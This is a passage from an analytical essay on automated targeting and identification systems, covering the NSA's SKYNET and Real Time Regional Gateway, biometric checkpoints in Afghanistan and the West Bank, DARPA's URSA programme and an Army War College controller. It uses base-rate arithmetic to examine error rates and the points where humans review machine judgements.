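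Some of the 21 may have been phones the program had learned from. The extra training numbers came from the NSA's own reports, and the agency was probably watching many of the people in them. The slides do not show whether the analysts removed these numbers before counting. The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not under surveillance, and the count does not show whether each was a new discovery or a false alarm.

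### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, and described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received recorded messages from him for broadcast.

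Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He said that his work required him to interview key people in the region, and that it was absurd to treat a journalist's contacts and phone logs as proof of membership. Peter Bergen, a writer on al-Qaeda who had known him for more than a decade, called him a first-class journalist. Files from bin Laden's house indicate that al-Qaeda regarded him as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with. The Committee to Protect Journalists noted that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants (CPJ, 2015).

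Somebody had probably put Zaidan on a watch list before SKYNET flagged him, because the slide already gives him a number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists. The government has never explained why he was listed. The program may have measured his behaviour quite accurately. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda may visit the same cities as its couriers and be in touch with some of the same people, but for a different purpose, which metadata do not record.

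His case also shows why agreement between a score and a watch list is weak evidence. An official may have listed him because of his contacts with al-Qaeda, and the program scored him highly because of his travel and calls, but he probably made many of those trips and calls for the same reporting that led to the contacts. Someone who saw both the listing and the score might think two independent sources had confirmed that he was a member of al-Qaeda.

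### Leads for analysts and signature strikes

The usual reply to Ball is that SKYNET produced leads, which analysts then examined. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The second set of slides gives this some support, as it includes a "human in the loop" who reads the program's travel reports, evaluates them and sets priorities. If the NSA worked as the slides describe, a person took over from the program after it produced a score.

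According to the slides, analysts at that point looked for common routes and meeting places, collected the identifiers of phones present there during a suspected meeting, and searched for shared contacts and handsets. They then repeated these steps with the phones they found and compared the results with other known and suspected identifiers. These checks could expose a coincidence, but most of them use the same kind of data as the score. An analyst who did nothing else would have learned a lot more about Zaidan's movements without finding out why he travelled. That would have required reading his reporting or asking someone who knew him.

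The suspicion that SKYNET scores have contributed to drone strikes arises largely because the United States has carried out signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in the Jordan Times, claims that most drone strikes are signature strikes and that a strike in Yemen almost certainly followed a software recommendation. It infers the claim about Yemen from the American reliance on signals data there and cites no record of the decision. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which confirms that phone records contributed to killings, but he did not say that a machine-learning score had selected anyone.

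Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises an Ars Technica article that linked the program's flaws to the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drone strikes since 2004. The slides cannot support that link, because the analysts were still describing preliminary results in June 2012, eight years after the strikes began. *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*, published by about:intel, more carefully describes SKYNET as a way of finding new people to watch, some of whom may later become targets for strikes. No public document traces anyone from a high score to an attack, or shows what other evidence a commander would have required.

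Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones and Big Data?* also calls it unlikely that the program selected targets alone. It argues that if officials did accept the program's selections uncritically, the legal concerns would be nearly the same as for an autonomous weapon system, even with a person formally in the loop. It says metadata were more likely one source among several, and in that case the law has no particular reason to treat a score differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong.

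That seems right as a matter of law, but in practice an informant has to know something about a man before accusing him, while a program can produce thousands of suspects nobody had thought about. Just Security raises a related concern, that armed forces spend far more on finding targets than on verifying who is a civilian. It also points out that belonging to a suspect network does not in itself make someone targetable.

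### The Real Time Regional Gateway

Much better evidence links another NSA system, the Real Time Regional Gateway, to raids and killings. The agency fielded it in Baghdad in early 2007 and had it working in Afghanistan by July 2008. The Intercept's *Mission Creep* (2019) describes the system using other documents from Snowden's archive. The gateway stored and processed intercepted communications close to the fighting so that soldiers could have the results within seconds or minutes. To cover Baghdad, it had to take in 100 million call records, 100 million records of internet activity and a million voice recordings every day.

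Most of the functions in these documents concern people the NSA was already looking for. The system worked out where each target probably slept and who travelled with him, and displayed the results on satellite images. It could alert analysts when someone used a chosen word on the phone or when it recognised a target's voice. In Iraq, analysts could not track one man who took his phone apart before going home, so they followed his wife's phone when she travelled to join him at weekends. A combat team raided the place it led them to.

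The Gateway was therefore used mostly at a later stage than SKYNET, which searched for unknown people. But the two stages overlapped. James Heath, the science adviser to the NSA's director, wrote that algorithms could now reveal "new targets of interest" in communications that the agency would previously have thrown away because it could not connect them with a known target. The list of a target's travelling companions could also put new people under suspicion. The documents that The Intercept describes do not include error rates like those in the SKYNET slides, so there is no way to repeat the base-rate calculation for the Gateway.

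An NSA presentation credited the system with a key role in 90 per cent of the operations in Afghanistan in 2011 that were developed from intercepted communications. It listed 2,270 capture-or-kill operations, about six a day, with 6,534 "enemies killed in action" and 1,117 people detained. (The Intercept gives the system's share of all combat operations as more than 70 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another.) The presentation did not define an enemy or mention how many of the dead were the wrong people. Nearly six people were killed for every one detained, so few of those identified had any chance to dispute the identification.

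General David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, called the system the most significant support of its kind in a decade. The NSA's deputy director described how an analyst could use it to warn a convoy of an ambush. Frank Bakke-Jensen, the defence minister of Norway, which supplied phone data to the system, argued that good intelligence also reduces the risk to civilians. But Kristian Berg Harpviken, a Norwegian researcher on Afghanistan, thought that the fast turnaround had made the intelligence harder to check and that the large number of operations had increased civilian casualties.

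Faster processing cannot correct a mistaken belief about whose phone is being tracked. In 2010, for example, American special forces attacked a parliamentary candidate's convoy in Afghanistan and killed a number of people. They were following a SIM card that they attributed to a senior Taliban leader, but it belonged to a relative of the candidate who was helping with the campaign. The Intercept does not establish whether the Gateway located the phone, but the location was correct. Kate Clark, who investigated the attack for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that the unit had relied on intercepted signals and did not know what people on the ground could have told it. She said the man was well known and that anyone who had asked would have learned he was not Taliban.

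## Biometric matching at checkpoints in Afghanistan, Iraq and the West Bank

The American special forces who attacked the candidate's convoy were wrong about who was carrying a SIM card. Identifying people by their fingerprints and irises largely avoids that mistake, because these can't be passed to someone else. US forces in Afghanistan recorded them from more than a million people and used them to decide whom to detain, question or keep off their bases. Such decisions usually get less scrutiny than a strike. A commander approves a planned strike on a particular man, but a soldier at a checkpoint may detain someone because a handheld device shows an alert.

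### Enrolling a population

The US Army began collecting biometric data from local people in Kosovo in the 1990s, to keep track of those it employed. It expanded the practice in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to *Biometrics-Enabled Intelligence* (2015), a US Army manual for intelligence staff, the Army gave its forces in Iraq biometric devices without a comprehensive plan for collecting, managing or using the data.

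Soldiers mainly used three devices. The Biometrics Automated Toolset was a laptop with a separate fingerprint reader, iris scanner and camera. The Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment combined all of these in a unit about the size of a large camera, and the Secure Electronic Enrollment Kit added a keyboard. To enrol someone, a soldier photographed the person's face, scanned their irises and fingerprints, and recorded their name, address and the circumstances of the meeting. Soldiers did this at roadside checkpoints, at the gates of bases and on patrol.

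*Defense Biometrics* (2012), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, reports more than 1.6 million enrolments in Afghanistan from 2004 to 2011. They covered at least 1.1 million people, some of whom soldiers enrolled more than once. US forces had more than 7,000 devices there, and GAO credits the system with identifying about 3,000 enemy combatants, or roughly one for every 530 enrolments.

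### From a scan to a detention

Without needing a network connection, the handheld first compared the scan with a watchlist in its own memory and could display a banner reading "match" or "no match". But the Pentagon's full watchlist was too big for a handheld, so units loaded a selection for each mission. The U.S. Army's *Biometrics on the ground and in the DOD* puts the capacity of the handheld used in Iraq at 10,000 people, while the list for Afghanistan alone had more than 33,000 by 2011. "No match" might therefore mean only that the person was not in the selection.

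After the mission, the unit uploaded its enrolments, which passed through a chain of servers to a central database in West Virginia. Software there compared them with earlier enrolments and with latent fingerprints, the marks people leave on things they touch.

The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Biometrics* (2014), a manual for all the US services, warns that a facial image cannot establish a match by itself. It also requires human examiners to confirm matches with latent prints. For a match with the watchlist, it gives six tiers of recommended action, once in the main text and again in a checklist for soldiers:

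| Tier | Main text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detain | Detain |
| 2 | Question; contact higher authority for guidance | Question |
| 3 | Assess | Further consideration |
| 4 | Do not hire; deny base access; disqualify for police or military training | No hire |
| 5 | Deny base access | Deny base access |
| 6 | Track movement; contact higher authority for guidance | No action required |

The manual tells soldiers to seek guidance about questioning someone or tracking his movements, but has no such note beside "Detain", the most serious step on the list. Officers presumably reviewed detentions afterwards, but by then the person was already in custody. The two versions of tier 6 also conflict. A soldier who followed the checklist would let the person go without reporting where the encounter took place.

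### Missed matches

Most of the faults GAO found made the system miss people. In the summer of 2011, Army officials discovered that about 4,000 biometric records from the Afghan watchlist had become separated from their identities. Someone whose record was affected could pass through a checkpoint without setting off an alert. The Army had collected the records between 2004 and 2008, and 1,800 were still separated in October 2011.

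Central Command told GAO that the office managing the biometric equipment was responsible for keeping the data complete and accurate, but that office said it was not.

Delays also meant that soldiers outside special operations often had to release a man before they knew whether his fingerprints were on a bomb, and GAO warned that it might be months or years before anyone stopped him again. The designers intended the data to reach West Virginia within four hours, but the whole exchange could take 15 days or more. Matching took only 22 minutes on average once the data arrived. Special operations forces used satellite links and usually had an answer within two to seven minutes.

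Poor training added to the misses. The Army found that commanders had often sent vehicle drivers on the biometrics course instead of military policemen, who were more likely to use the devices. The Marines once assigned musicians to biometrics missions without training them before deployment. Soldiers sometimes recorded the left hand as the right, or labelled a profile photograph as a frontal one. A later GAO audit concluded that operators lacked confidence in the technology, according to Defense One's *GAO Finds Pentagon Still Struggling with Biometrics* (2017).

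### Who decided that a listed person was a threat

A match can correctly identify a man who should not be on the list. A soldier can easily overlook this because he sees the match and the instruction to detain together.

People decided who went on the list before the checkpoint encounter. Intelligence analysts linked a person's biometrics to other people, events and reports. Biometric Update's *Biometrics play significant role in new US Army intelligence doctrine* reports that units in the field could nominate names, and that the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center checked the nominations against Pentagon and intelligence standards. This was a real hand-over point, and unlike SKYNET it did not start from a machine's score. But the handhelds carried only unclassified information, so the soldier could not examine any secret reports behind the listing.

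The quality of the evidence must have varied widely. In one case GAO describes, soldiers enrolled a man in March 2009. His fingerprints turned up on a piece of evidence two years later, and in November 2011 he volunteered his biometrics again when he applied for a job with the Americans. The match was good evidence that he had touched the object. Fingerprints inside a bomb would be hard to explain innocently, but if they were on a battery or a roll of tape, he might have sold it. Other people may have been listed because of an informant's report, which a fingerprint match does nothing to confirm.

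GAO gives no rate for false matches or mistaken listings, but some invented rates show why the listings deserve more attention. If the system had wrongly matched one in 10,000 of the 1.6 million enrolments to someone on the list, it would have produced 160 false matches. If analysts had wrongly listed one person in ten, about 300 of the 3,000 "enemy combatants" would have been harmless people whom the device had recognised correctly. A second scan might expose a false match, but it would match a wrongly listed person to the same entry again.

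GAO's figure of 3,000 therefore measures how often the system found people the military already suspected. The audit does not report how many of them a court, or even a second analyst, later judged to be insurgents.

Army officials also read too much into the absence of a match. In the U.S. Army's *Biometrics giving Afghans an identity*, an officer says enrolment helps innocent men find work because it is "not only proof of involvement, but also proof of non-involvement". The absence of a match may well have helped a man get a job, but it proved only that the Americans had not linked him to anything. He could have avoided leaving fingerprints by wearing gloves, for example.

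Removing someone from the watchlist was harder to arrange than adding them. The Air Land Sea Application Center manual says that records are added, updated and removed over time, but not who decides on removals or how a listed person could request one. Someone refused a job may not have known that he was listed. GAO made seven recommendations, on training, data transmission and sharing lessons, but none on reviewing old listings. The central database kept enrolments for future matching, so someone taken off the watchlist could still have a file there.

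### Red Wolf and Blue Wolf

Israeli forces have tested biometric identification of Palestinians since 1999. Their recent systems rely heavily on faces, which are easier to scan than fingerprints but, according to the American manual, insufficient by themselves. Most of the public evidence about these systems comes from Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), which draws on visits to Hebron and East Jerusalem and on testimony from residents and Israeli soldiers.

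The research in Hebron focused on H2, the part of the city under full Israeli control, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 settlers live. After a wave of actual and alleged stabbings in 2015, Israel closed most of the area to Palestinians who were not registered residents. Palestinians, unlike settlers, have to pass through checkpoints to reach work, school, hospitals and their own homes. Amnesty counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors at Checkpoint 56.

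The checkpoints use a database called Wolf Pack, which holds Palestinians' photographs, addresses, family members and permits, and records whether the authorities want them. At first, a soldier who stopped a Palestinian had to telephone an operator, who looked the person up and told the soldier whether to allow passage or make an arrest. The person often waited a long time for the answer. The Israel Security Agency, Israel's domestic intelligence service, shares the information and determines who should be arrested. So, as in Afghanistan, someone other than the soldier had usually decided whether the person was a threat.

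Blue Wolf is a phone app that gives soldiers the same information without the call. A soldier photographs a person's face, and the app retrieves their file. One soldier said it could also give "an option to detain, arrest, release", though it is unclear from his words whether the app displayed an order or a choice. An activist in Hebron told Amnesty that soldiers' behaviour changed as soon as they scanned a face and saw the information.

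Red Wolf, which witnesses first encountered in 2022, is used at the checkpoints themselves. Amnesty International UK reports strong evidence that it is linked to the other two systems. According to Jordan News, the software scans people's faces and shows the soldier green to let someone through, yellow to stop them for questioning or red to arrest them.

A soldier's testimony reproduced on the blog Elder of Ziyon differs slightly. He enters the person's identity card into the system, which shows green, yellow or red. If it shows green, the person still goes through a security check. Yellow means something like "unidentified", and the soldier phones a regional office, which tells him what to do. If it shows red, he follows a protocol of locking the turnstile and calling for someone to collect the person.

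If this account is typical, the soldier has little to decide. The office decides what to do about a yellow signal, and he follows the protocol for a red one. He describes no step at which he could overrule a signal he thought was wrong. By his account, a yellow signal also doesn't have to mean that a person is suspected of anything. He can be stopped simply because the system does not recognize him, perhaps because he has never been photographed.

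When Red Wolf fails to recognise someone, soldiers enter the person's details so that it can recognise them next time. With Blue Wolf, commanders in Hebron made enrolment a competition between units. Two soldiers who served there in 2020 said that the app ranked units by the number of faces they photographed, that the highest scores exceeded 1,000 a week, and that the winning battalion received prizes. The competition rewarded soldiers for stopping people even when they had no reason to suspect them.

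Amnesty concludes that the systems help maintain apartheid, restrict movement arbitrarily and violate the right to privacy. It accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims, but calls their implementation disproportionate and discriminatory. It wants Israel to stop using facial recognition to identify Palestinians in the occupied territories. Better accuracy would not resolve this objection, because Amnesty opposes the systems even when they identify people correctly.

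The Israeli military replied that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. It had earlier argued that the cameras in Hebron let soldiers identify people and respond to incidents faster and at lower cost. Amnesty did not approach Israeli officials during its research, and wrote to the government only on 19 April 2023, shortly before publication. This weakens the report as an account of the official rules, but matters less for its account of what happened at the turnstiles, which both soldiers and residents described.

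### Can reversible mistakes justify more automation?

There is a reasonable case for letting machines do more at a checkpoint than in an air strike. A soldier can apologise to a man he has wrongly detained and send him home, whereas a bomber he misses can kill people. Automation can also help innocent people. Blue Wolf's instant answer can spare them a long wait beside the road, and a fingerprint can clear a man who shares a militant's name.

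Even a low error rate produces many wrongful stops when people cross checkpoints every day. Suppose a resident of Hebron crosses a checkpoint twice a day, and the system wrongly stops people on 1 per cent of crossings. He would be stopped about seven times a year, and 5,000 residents like him would be stopped more than 36,000 times in total. In practice the stops would be less evenly distributed, because someone who is wrongly listed may be stopped at every crossing and could lose his job as a result.

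The record of a stop may also remain after the person is released. GAO defines biometrics-enabled intelligence partly as information that "facilitates individual targeting" and reveals movement patterns, and the U.S. Army manual lists the confirmation of high-value targets among its uses. An analyst who later finds three stops in a man's file may suspect him, even if one mistaken entry caused all three. In Gaza, Israel has used surveillance data to compile lists of suspected militants for attack. The sources on Hebron do not document anyone being put on such a list because of a checkpoint scan, but a military that keeps the data can use it for purposes that the soldier at the checkpoint did not consider.

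It is harder to tell how much these systems alienate the population. Pendall and Sieg (2014), writing in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, argue that biometrics took away insurgents' anonymity in eastern Afghanistan, increased arrests and warrants, and won support from Afghan officials. But arrests would also rise if the watchlist contained many innocent people. Amnesty records residents who feel anxious and constantly watched, but does not measure whether this leads anyone to support an armed group. Counterinsurgents should still worry about alienation, because even a system that stops the right people every day can humiliate everyone else in the queue.

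Reversibility is a good argument for automating the quick clearance of people who match nothing, and perhaps for a stop of a few minutes while someone checks, but it is a weak one for automatic detention. A detained man can be released only if somebody with access to the evidence reviews it again, and a soldier who sees a correct match has no particular reason to ask for that.

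## Sorting threats from civilians on patrol: DARPA's URSA programme

When a patrol in a city meets a stranger who is not on any watchlist, the soldiers often have only his behaviour to go on and a few seconds to interpret it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, tried to give soldiers more information and more time with its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme. Drones and ground sensors would go ahead of the patrol, detect people, warn them, record how they responded and pass the record to a soldier.

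The programme also had a rule for when the machine should bring in a human. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, said in Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* that his team used autonomy "where suspicion is low" and reverted to a human in the loop as suspicion increased. The hand-over point therefore depended on the level of suspicion the machine assigned to a person, rather than on a fixed step such as nomination or approval.

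### A checkpoint without a barrier

Root's model was the traffic checkpoint. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, he describes a van approaching at 55 miles an hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds from seeing the van to the moment it could explode, and it covers about 370 metres in that time. They can't tell from the outside whether it is full of explosives or children, so they test the driver. They put out a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire warning shots, depending on the rules of engagement. Root said that even driving past several signals does not make the van a target, but that at some point the driver has failed too many tests.

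URSA would do the same with people on foot. A drone might tell a pedestrian to turn north, check whether he did, and try again if he did not.

The trade publication GCN gives DARPA's own example. A sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual pedestrian routes. A drone warns him by loudspeaker, and he runs into a building. URSA recognises him when he leaves by a door at the other end and sends a second drone, which finds him heading for a restricted area again. This drone sets off a flash-bang, a non-lethal device that produces a loud noise and a bright flash, and gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies directly in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him. He keeps walking in the same direction at the same pace. URSA then alerts its human supervisor and provides a summary.

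In the example, the system warns the man twice, uses a flash-bang on him and blocks his way with a drone before the supervisor hears about him. No person approves any of these steps, so a human is at most on the loop. Root told FCW that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own", which is hard to reconcile with the example unless the supervisor was watching all along.

The man's behaviour was also ambiguous. Root suggested that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building, so the man may have run indoors because he thought the drone was telling him to. A pedestrian outside his own house may never have heard a drone talk, whereas a driver at a checkpoint can see the soldiers and knows what a stop sign means. Root admitted that there was little data on how people respond to such drones, and that he was not convinced the idea would work.

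### Contracts, ethicists and tests

DARPA planned two phases over 36 months. FCW lists four companies in the first phase (Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology), with contracts worth $22.6 million in total. Root expected to keep about two of them. Kitware, a software company on Soar Technology's team, says DARPA kept only that team, though it counts three teams in the first phase rather than four. Kitware's job was to detect people in video from fixed cameras, drones and ground robots, recognise them when they reappeared and identify what they were doing. The second phase included field tests until spring 2022.

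DARPA consulted ethicists before it had any contractors. A panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics met every three months and gave written technical guidance. Root told Defense One that he did not know whether the technology would work but knew it would be "far more ethical". His claim seems premature, because nobody can judge how ethical such a system is without knowing how often it mistakes civilians for threats.

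One of the advisers, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was happy for machines to present facts but less comfortable with them making judgements. The distinction is useful, but URSA had to do both. It could report that a man had ignored two warnings, but it also had to judge whether he was suspicious enough for it to call the supervisor.

Daniels and Williams (2020) describe more of the ethical work in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*. They belonged to a team at the Institute for Defense Analyses that studied URSA with DARPA funding. They recommend that developers walk through a whole mission in detail to find the hand-over points, and leave operators enough time to review the machine's decisions. They also warn that little research exists on how reliably software recognises certain kinds of human behaviour, and that descriptions of the places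 where a system will operate often depend on veterans' anecdotes. Neither they nor Root gives an example of the ethicists' advice changing URSA.

There appear to be no published error rates for URSA, though DARPA probably has the data to calculate them. Ravenswood Solutions, a subcontractor for the tests, says it supplied 150 role players, who acted as hostile or harmless people and reacted to the system's probes. It tracked and filmed them, and handed over the recordings and survey answers after each event. The testers therefore knew who was supposed to be hostile, unlike the NSA when it scored phone users in Pakistan.

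DARPA had also chosen to measure URSA's success by comparing its sensitivity (the share of real threats it recognises) and specificity (the share of harmless people it clears) with those of an unaided person, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*. Higher sensitivity means fewer missed threats, and higher specificity means fewer false alarms. But the unaided person could only watch, while URSA could also issue warnings. If URSA did better, the improvement might have come entirely from the warnings, and a soldier with a loudspeaker might have done just as well. A fairer test would let both the person and the machine use warnings.

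On 12 April 2023, DARPA demonstrated URSA to senior leaders of the US military police. Colonel Jonathan Bennett, who commanded one of the brigades represented, wrote that the leaders were "highly impressed" and were considering the technology for detention operations, area security and force protection. He reported no performance figures. The leaders were still discussing with DARPA whether to include URSA in a training exercise. There seems to be no public record of US forces using it in a conflict.

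### Three ignored warnings

Real error rates are not available, so this example uses invented ones to show how the rule would work. Suppose 10,000 people are out in a district and one in 100 is hostile. Each time a drone gives a warning, 80 per cent of the hostile people and 20 per cent of the civilians ignore it. The drones warn everyone once, then repeat the warning only to those who ignored the last one.

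Since a hostile person is four times as likely as a civilian to ignore a warning, each ignored warning quadruples the odds that someone is hostile. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 4 to 99 after one ignored warning, 16 to 99 after two and 64 to 99 after three. The probability that the person is hostile therefore rises from 1% to about 4%, 14% and 39%.

| Warnings ignored | Hostile people remaining | Civilians remaining | Suspicion | Hostile people cleared so far |
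|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 1,980 | about 4% | 20 |
| 2 | 64 | 396 | about 14% | 36 |
| 3 | 51 | 79 | about 39% | 49 |

The warnings are informative because they narrow 10,000 people down to the 130 who ignore all three. About two in five of those 130 are hostile, so most are civilians.

The calculation also assumes, often wrongly, that the warnings are independent, meaning that a civilian who ignored the first is no more likely than any other civilian to ignore the second. A deaf man will ignore the second spoken warning for the same reason he ignored the first. If everyone who ignored the first warning had a lasting reason of this kind, repeating it would add no information. Suspicion should then stay near 4 per cent, but a machine that assumed independence would report 39 per cent.

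Suppose only 5 per cent of civilians cannot hear or understand the warnings, and the others ignore them just often enough that 20 per cent of all civilians still ignore the first one. About 530 civilians would then ignore all three, instead of 79, and suspicion should reach only about 9 per cent.

Root himself mentioned deafness and street noise, and proposed changing the method, for instance by shining a laser on the ground to check that the person could see it. DARPA's example similarly moves from a voice to a bang to a light. This should help with a deaf man, but less with someone who does not know how he is meant to respond to a drone, or who understands but has to collect his daughter from the other side of the restricted area.

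The share of hostile people also affects how to interpret a test with role players. If 75 of the 150 had played insurgents and behaved according to the same invented percentages, 60 of them would have ignored the first warning, along with 15 of the harmless players. Four out of five people flagged would have been hostile, compared with one in 25 in the district. An observer could reasonably be impressed by such a demonstration, even though the same system would mostly flag civilians on a real street.

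### What happens when suspicion decides

Root's rule is attractive because a supervisor cannot study every pedestrian in a city, and it makes sense to save his attention for the doubtful cases. If he spent one minute on each person, he would need about 34 hours if he were called after one ignored warning. If he were called after two, he would need less than 8 hours, and after three, just over 2. By then he would also have more evidence about each person than a soldier at a checkpoint gets in 15 seconds.

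But this safeguard depends on the machine's threat estimate, which it is supposed to check. If the machine treats a deaf man's silence as a sign of threat, the supervisor can correct the mistake, but he first sees the man in a summary of three refusals. A similar series of actions interpreted as suspicious misled the team that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul. If the machine underestimates the threat someone poses, it doesn't alert the supervisor, so nobody is there to correct the mistake.

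In the invented district, the machine would clear 20 hostile people after the first warning and 49 by the end. An insurgent could quite easily learn to get himself cleared by obeying the drone, then come back an hour later by another street. After he obeyed one warning, suspicion of him would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent, when it should rise. Re-identification might catch him on his return, but it could also confuse him with somebody else and attach his record to that person.

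Public accounts of URSA do not describe any human review of the people it clears. The soldiers on patrol are a partial safeguard, because they are still coming and can check for threats themselves. Root disliked describing URSA as a way to find targets and preferred to see it as a way to get civilians out of danger. A missed insurgent matters less for that purpose, provided that the soldiers do not become less alert because the system has cleared the street.

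To find out how many insurgents the system missed, the supervisor would have to check a random sample of the people it cleared. This would be tedious, because if he reviewed one in 20 of the 7,940 people who obeyed the first warning, he would examine about 400 and could expect to find one who was hostile. But without such a sample, the force would learn about missed insurgents only from attacks.

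The warnings can also produce the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Root acknowledged this too, telling FCW that angry suspects are often innocent, that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone, and that the system could end up "terrorizing the population". Suppose the second warning is a flash-bang, and 60 per cent of the civilians who receive it panic or lose their temper in a way that the machine counts as refusal. Suspicion after two warnings should be about 5 per cent, but a machine still using the original figures would calculate 14 per cent.

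His answers were to employ behavioural psychologists, to run experiments with people and robots, and to begin with gentle probes, using intrusive ones only where there was already some suspicion. In October 2020 DARPA also asked researchers for a library of interactions that would not raise tensions, under the name Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). The announcement, as reproduced by Intelligence Community News, says that threats are too rare for AI to pick out by passive watching alone. That is a good reason to try warnings, but it does not show that people who dislike drones will react to a warning differently from people who plan to attack.

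When Root was asked, in effect, whether URSA would be right, he said "absolutely not", but that it would be better than "the nothing we have now". But soldiers already have their own judgement, which the NEED announcement calls the most reliable method available, despite their bias and poor memory.

Some of the difficulty would disappear if the decision to hand over to a human depended on what the machine was about to do, as well as on its estimate of the threat. Daniels and Williams lean towards this view. They argue that because the law treats unknown people as civilians, a machine unsure of someone's status would have to check with a human before acting in a way that might do that person disproportionate harm. Whether a flash-bang at a safe distance is that harmful is debatable, though it might be for an elderly man with a heart condition. If a human had to approve each flash-bang, the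 drones could still give spoken warnings by themselves. In the invented district, the supervisor would have to consider 2,060 flash-bangs if they were the second step, which might be a reason to use fewer.

What the supervisor decides after the machine alerts him also matters. DARPA's *URSA* programme page says that the system would help to establish positive identification before troops made contact, and that humans would decide whether to escalate or reduce the response. A soldier could take this to mean that he decides only how to respond, after the machine has determined who is hostile. Defense One, by contrast, reports that a person would judge the risk. That is much safer, because ignoring a drone is not taking part in hostilities, and a man with a 39 per cent chance of being hostile is still more likely to be a civilian.

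### A controller that skips human checks

A design from the US Army War College also uses the machine's estimate to determine how much people do, but in nearly the opposite way. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe a controller that decides which steps of an attack need human verification. They designed it for large-scale combat against another army, where they expect thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles and other equipment. They say counterinsurgency is different because the targets are individuals or small groups hidden among the population and can take weeks or months to develop.

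In their design, software searches satellite images for targets, matches each target with a weapon and estimates the risk to civilians and friendly troops. If analysts had to check every detection, a queue would form, and some targets would move away or attack while they were in it. The controller shortens the queue by using the software's confidence that it has recognised the target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which he sets with something like a dial.

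Nine rules determine the amount of human involvement from the inputs. For example, involvement is highest when confidence and tolerance are both low, and lowest when both are high. The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in confidence does not suddenly remove a human check.

In the paper's example, the commander's tolerance is 33 out of 100, which counts as half low and half moderate. The software's confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller assigns 0 to minimum involvement, 0.5 to moderate and 1 to maximum, then averages the results. If the four rules give moderate, minimum, maximum and moderate involvement (an assumption made here to complete the sum), the average is 0.5, which falls within the range for moderate involvement (0.25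 to 0.75).

With maximum involvement, a person must verify the software's output at every stage. With moderate involvement, a person steps in only if the software's confidence or its risk assessment fails a strict threshold. With minimum involvement, the software does everything up to the last stage, where an officer always reviews the information and decides whether to authorise the attack.

URSA calls in a human when the machine rates someone as more suspicious, while the controller removes checks when the machine becomes more confident. Removing checks may be sensible for tanks in open country, since a tank is a military object whoever is inside it, but it could be disastrous for people in a counterinsurgency. Software may be 95 per cent confident that an image shows a man with a rifle without providing any evidence of whether he is an insurgent or a guard. The man with the highest score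 would also get the fewest checks, and the NSA's program gave one of its highest scores to a journalist.

The commander's ability to set the tolerance for risk offers some protection. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to set it low in a counterinsurgency or a crowded city, which would bring people back into more of the steps. But a commander can also raise it when troops are in trouble, and the added risk of mistaken identification then falls largely on civilians who have no say in the setting.

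The software's confidence score is a doubtful guide in any case. The authors acknowledge that software is likely to make mistakes with images unlike those it learned from, such as images of half-hidden targets in winter when it trained on exposed ones in summer. It can give a wrong answer a high score, and the controller would then cancel the check that might have caught the mistake. They propose that analysts inspect some of the raw images without cues from the software, to find targets it missed. URSA seems to lack this step.

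Everything else then depends on the officer who approves attacks. With minimum human involvement, that officer would be the first person to look at the target. If ten officers each worked 12 hours a day and shared 2,000 targets a day, they would have 3.6 minutes for each. The paper suggests relieving this bottleneck by giving more officers the authority to approve attacks, or by passing targets to less busy units.

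They have not tested the controller, and propose experiments as the next step. They also suggest that an AI system might eventually replace the nine rules and learn when to involve people, with penalties when a human had to correct it. Unless people also checked a random sample of its decisions, such a system could learn to involve them too rarely, because fewer reviews would lead to fewer corrections even if its decisions were no better.

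## Detecting objects in drone video: Project Maven

As far as the public record shows, URSA was never used in war. US forces began using Project Maven in war within about eight months of its approval in 2017 and have used it ever since. It began as a program that marked objects in drone video. By 2026 it had become software that helps find targets, match them with weapons and send them up the chain of command for approval.

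### More video than analysts could watch

In 2017 the United States was fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria largely from the air, and its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes analysts spending sixteen hours a day watching video feeds for tiny anomalies that might signal a threat. The problem was older than that campaign. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

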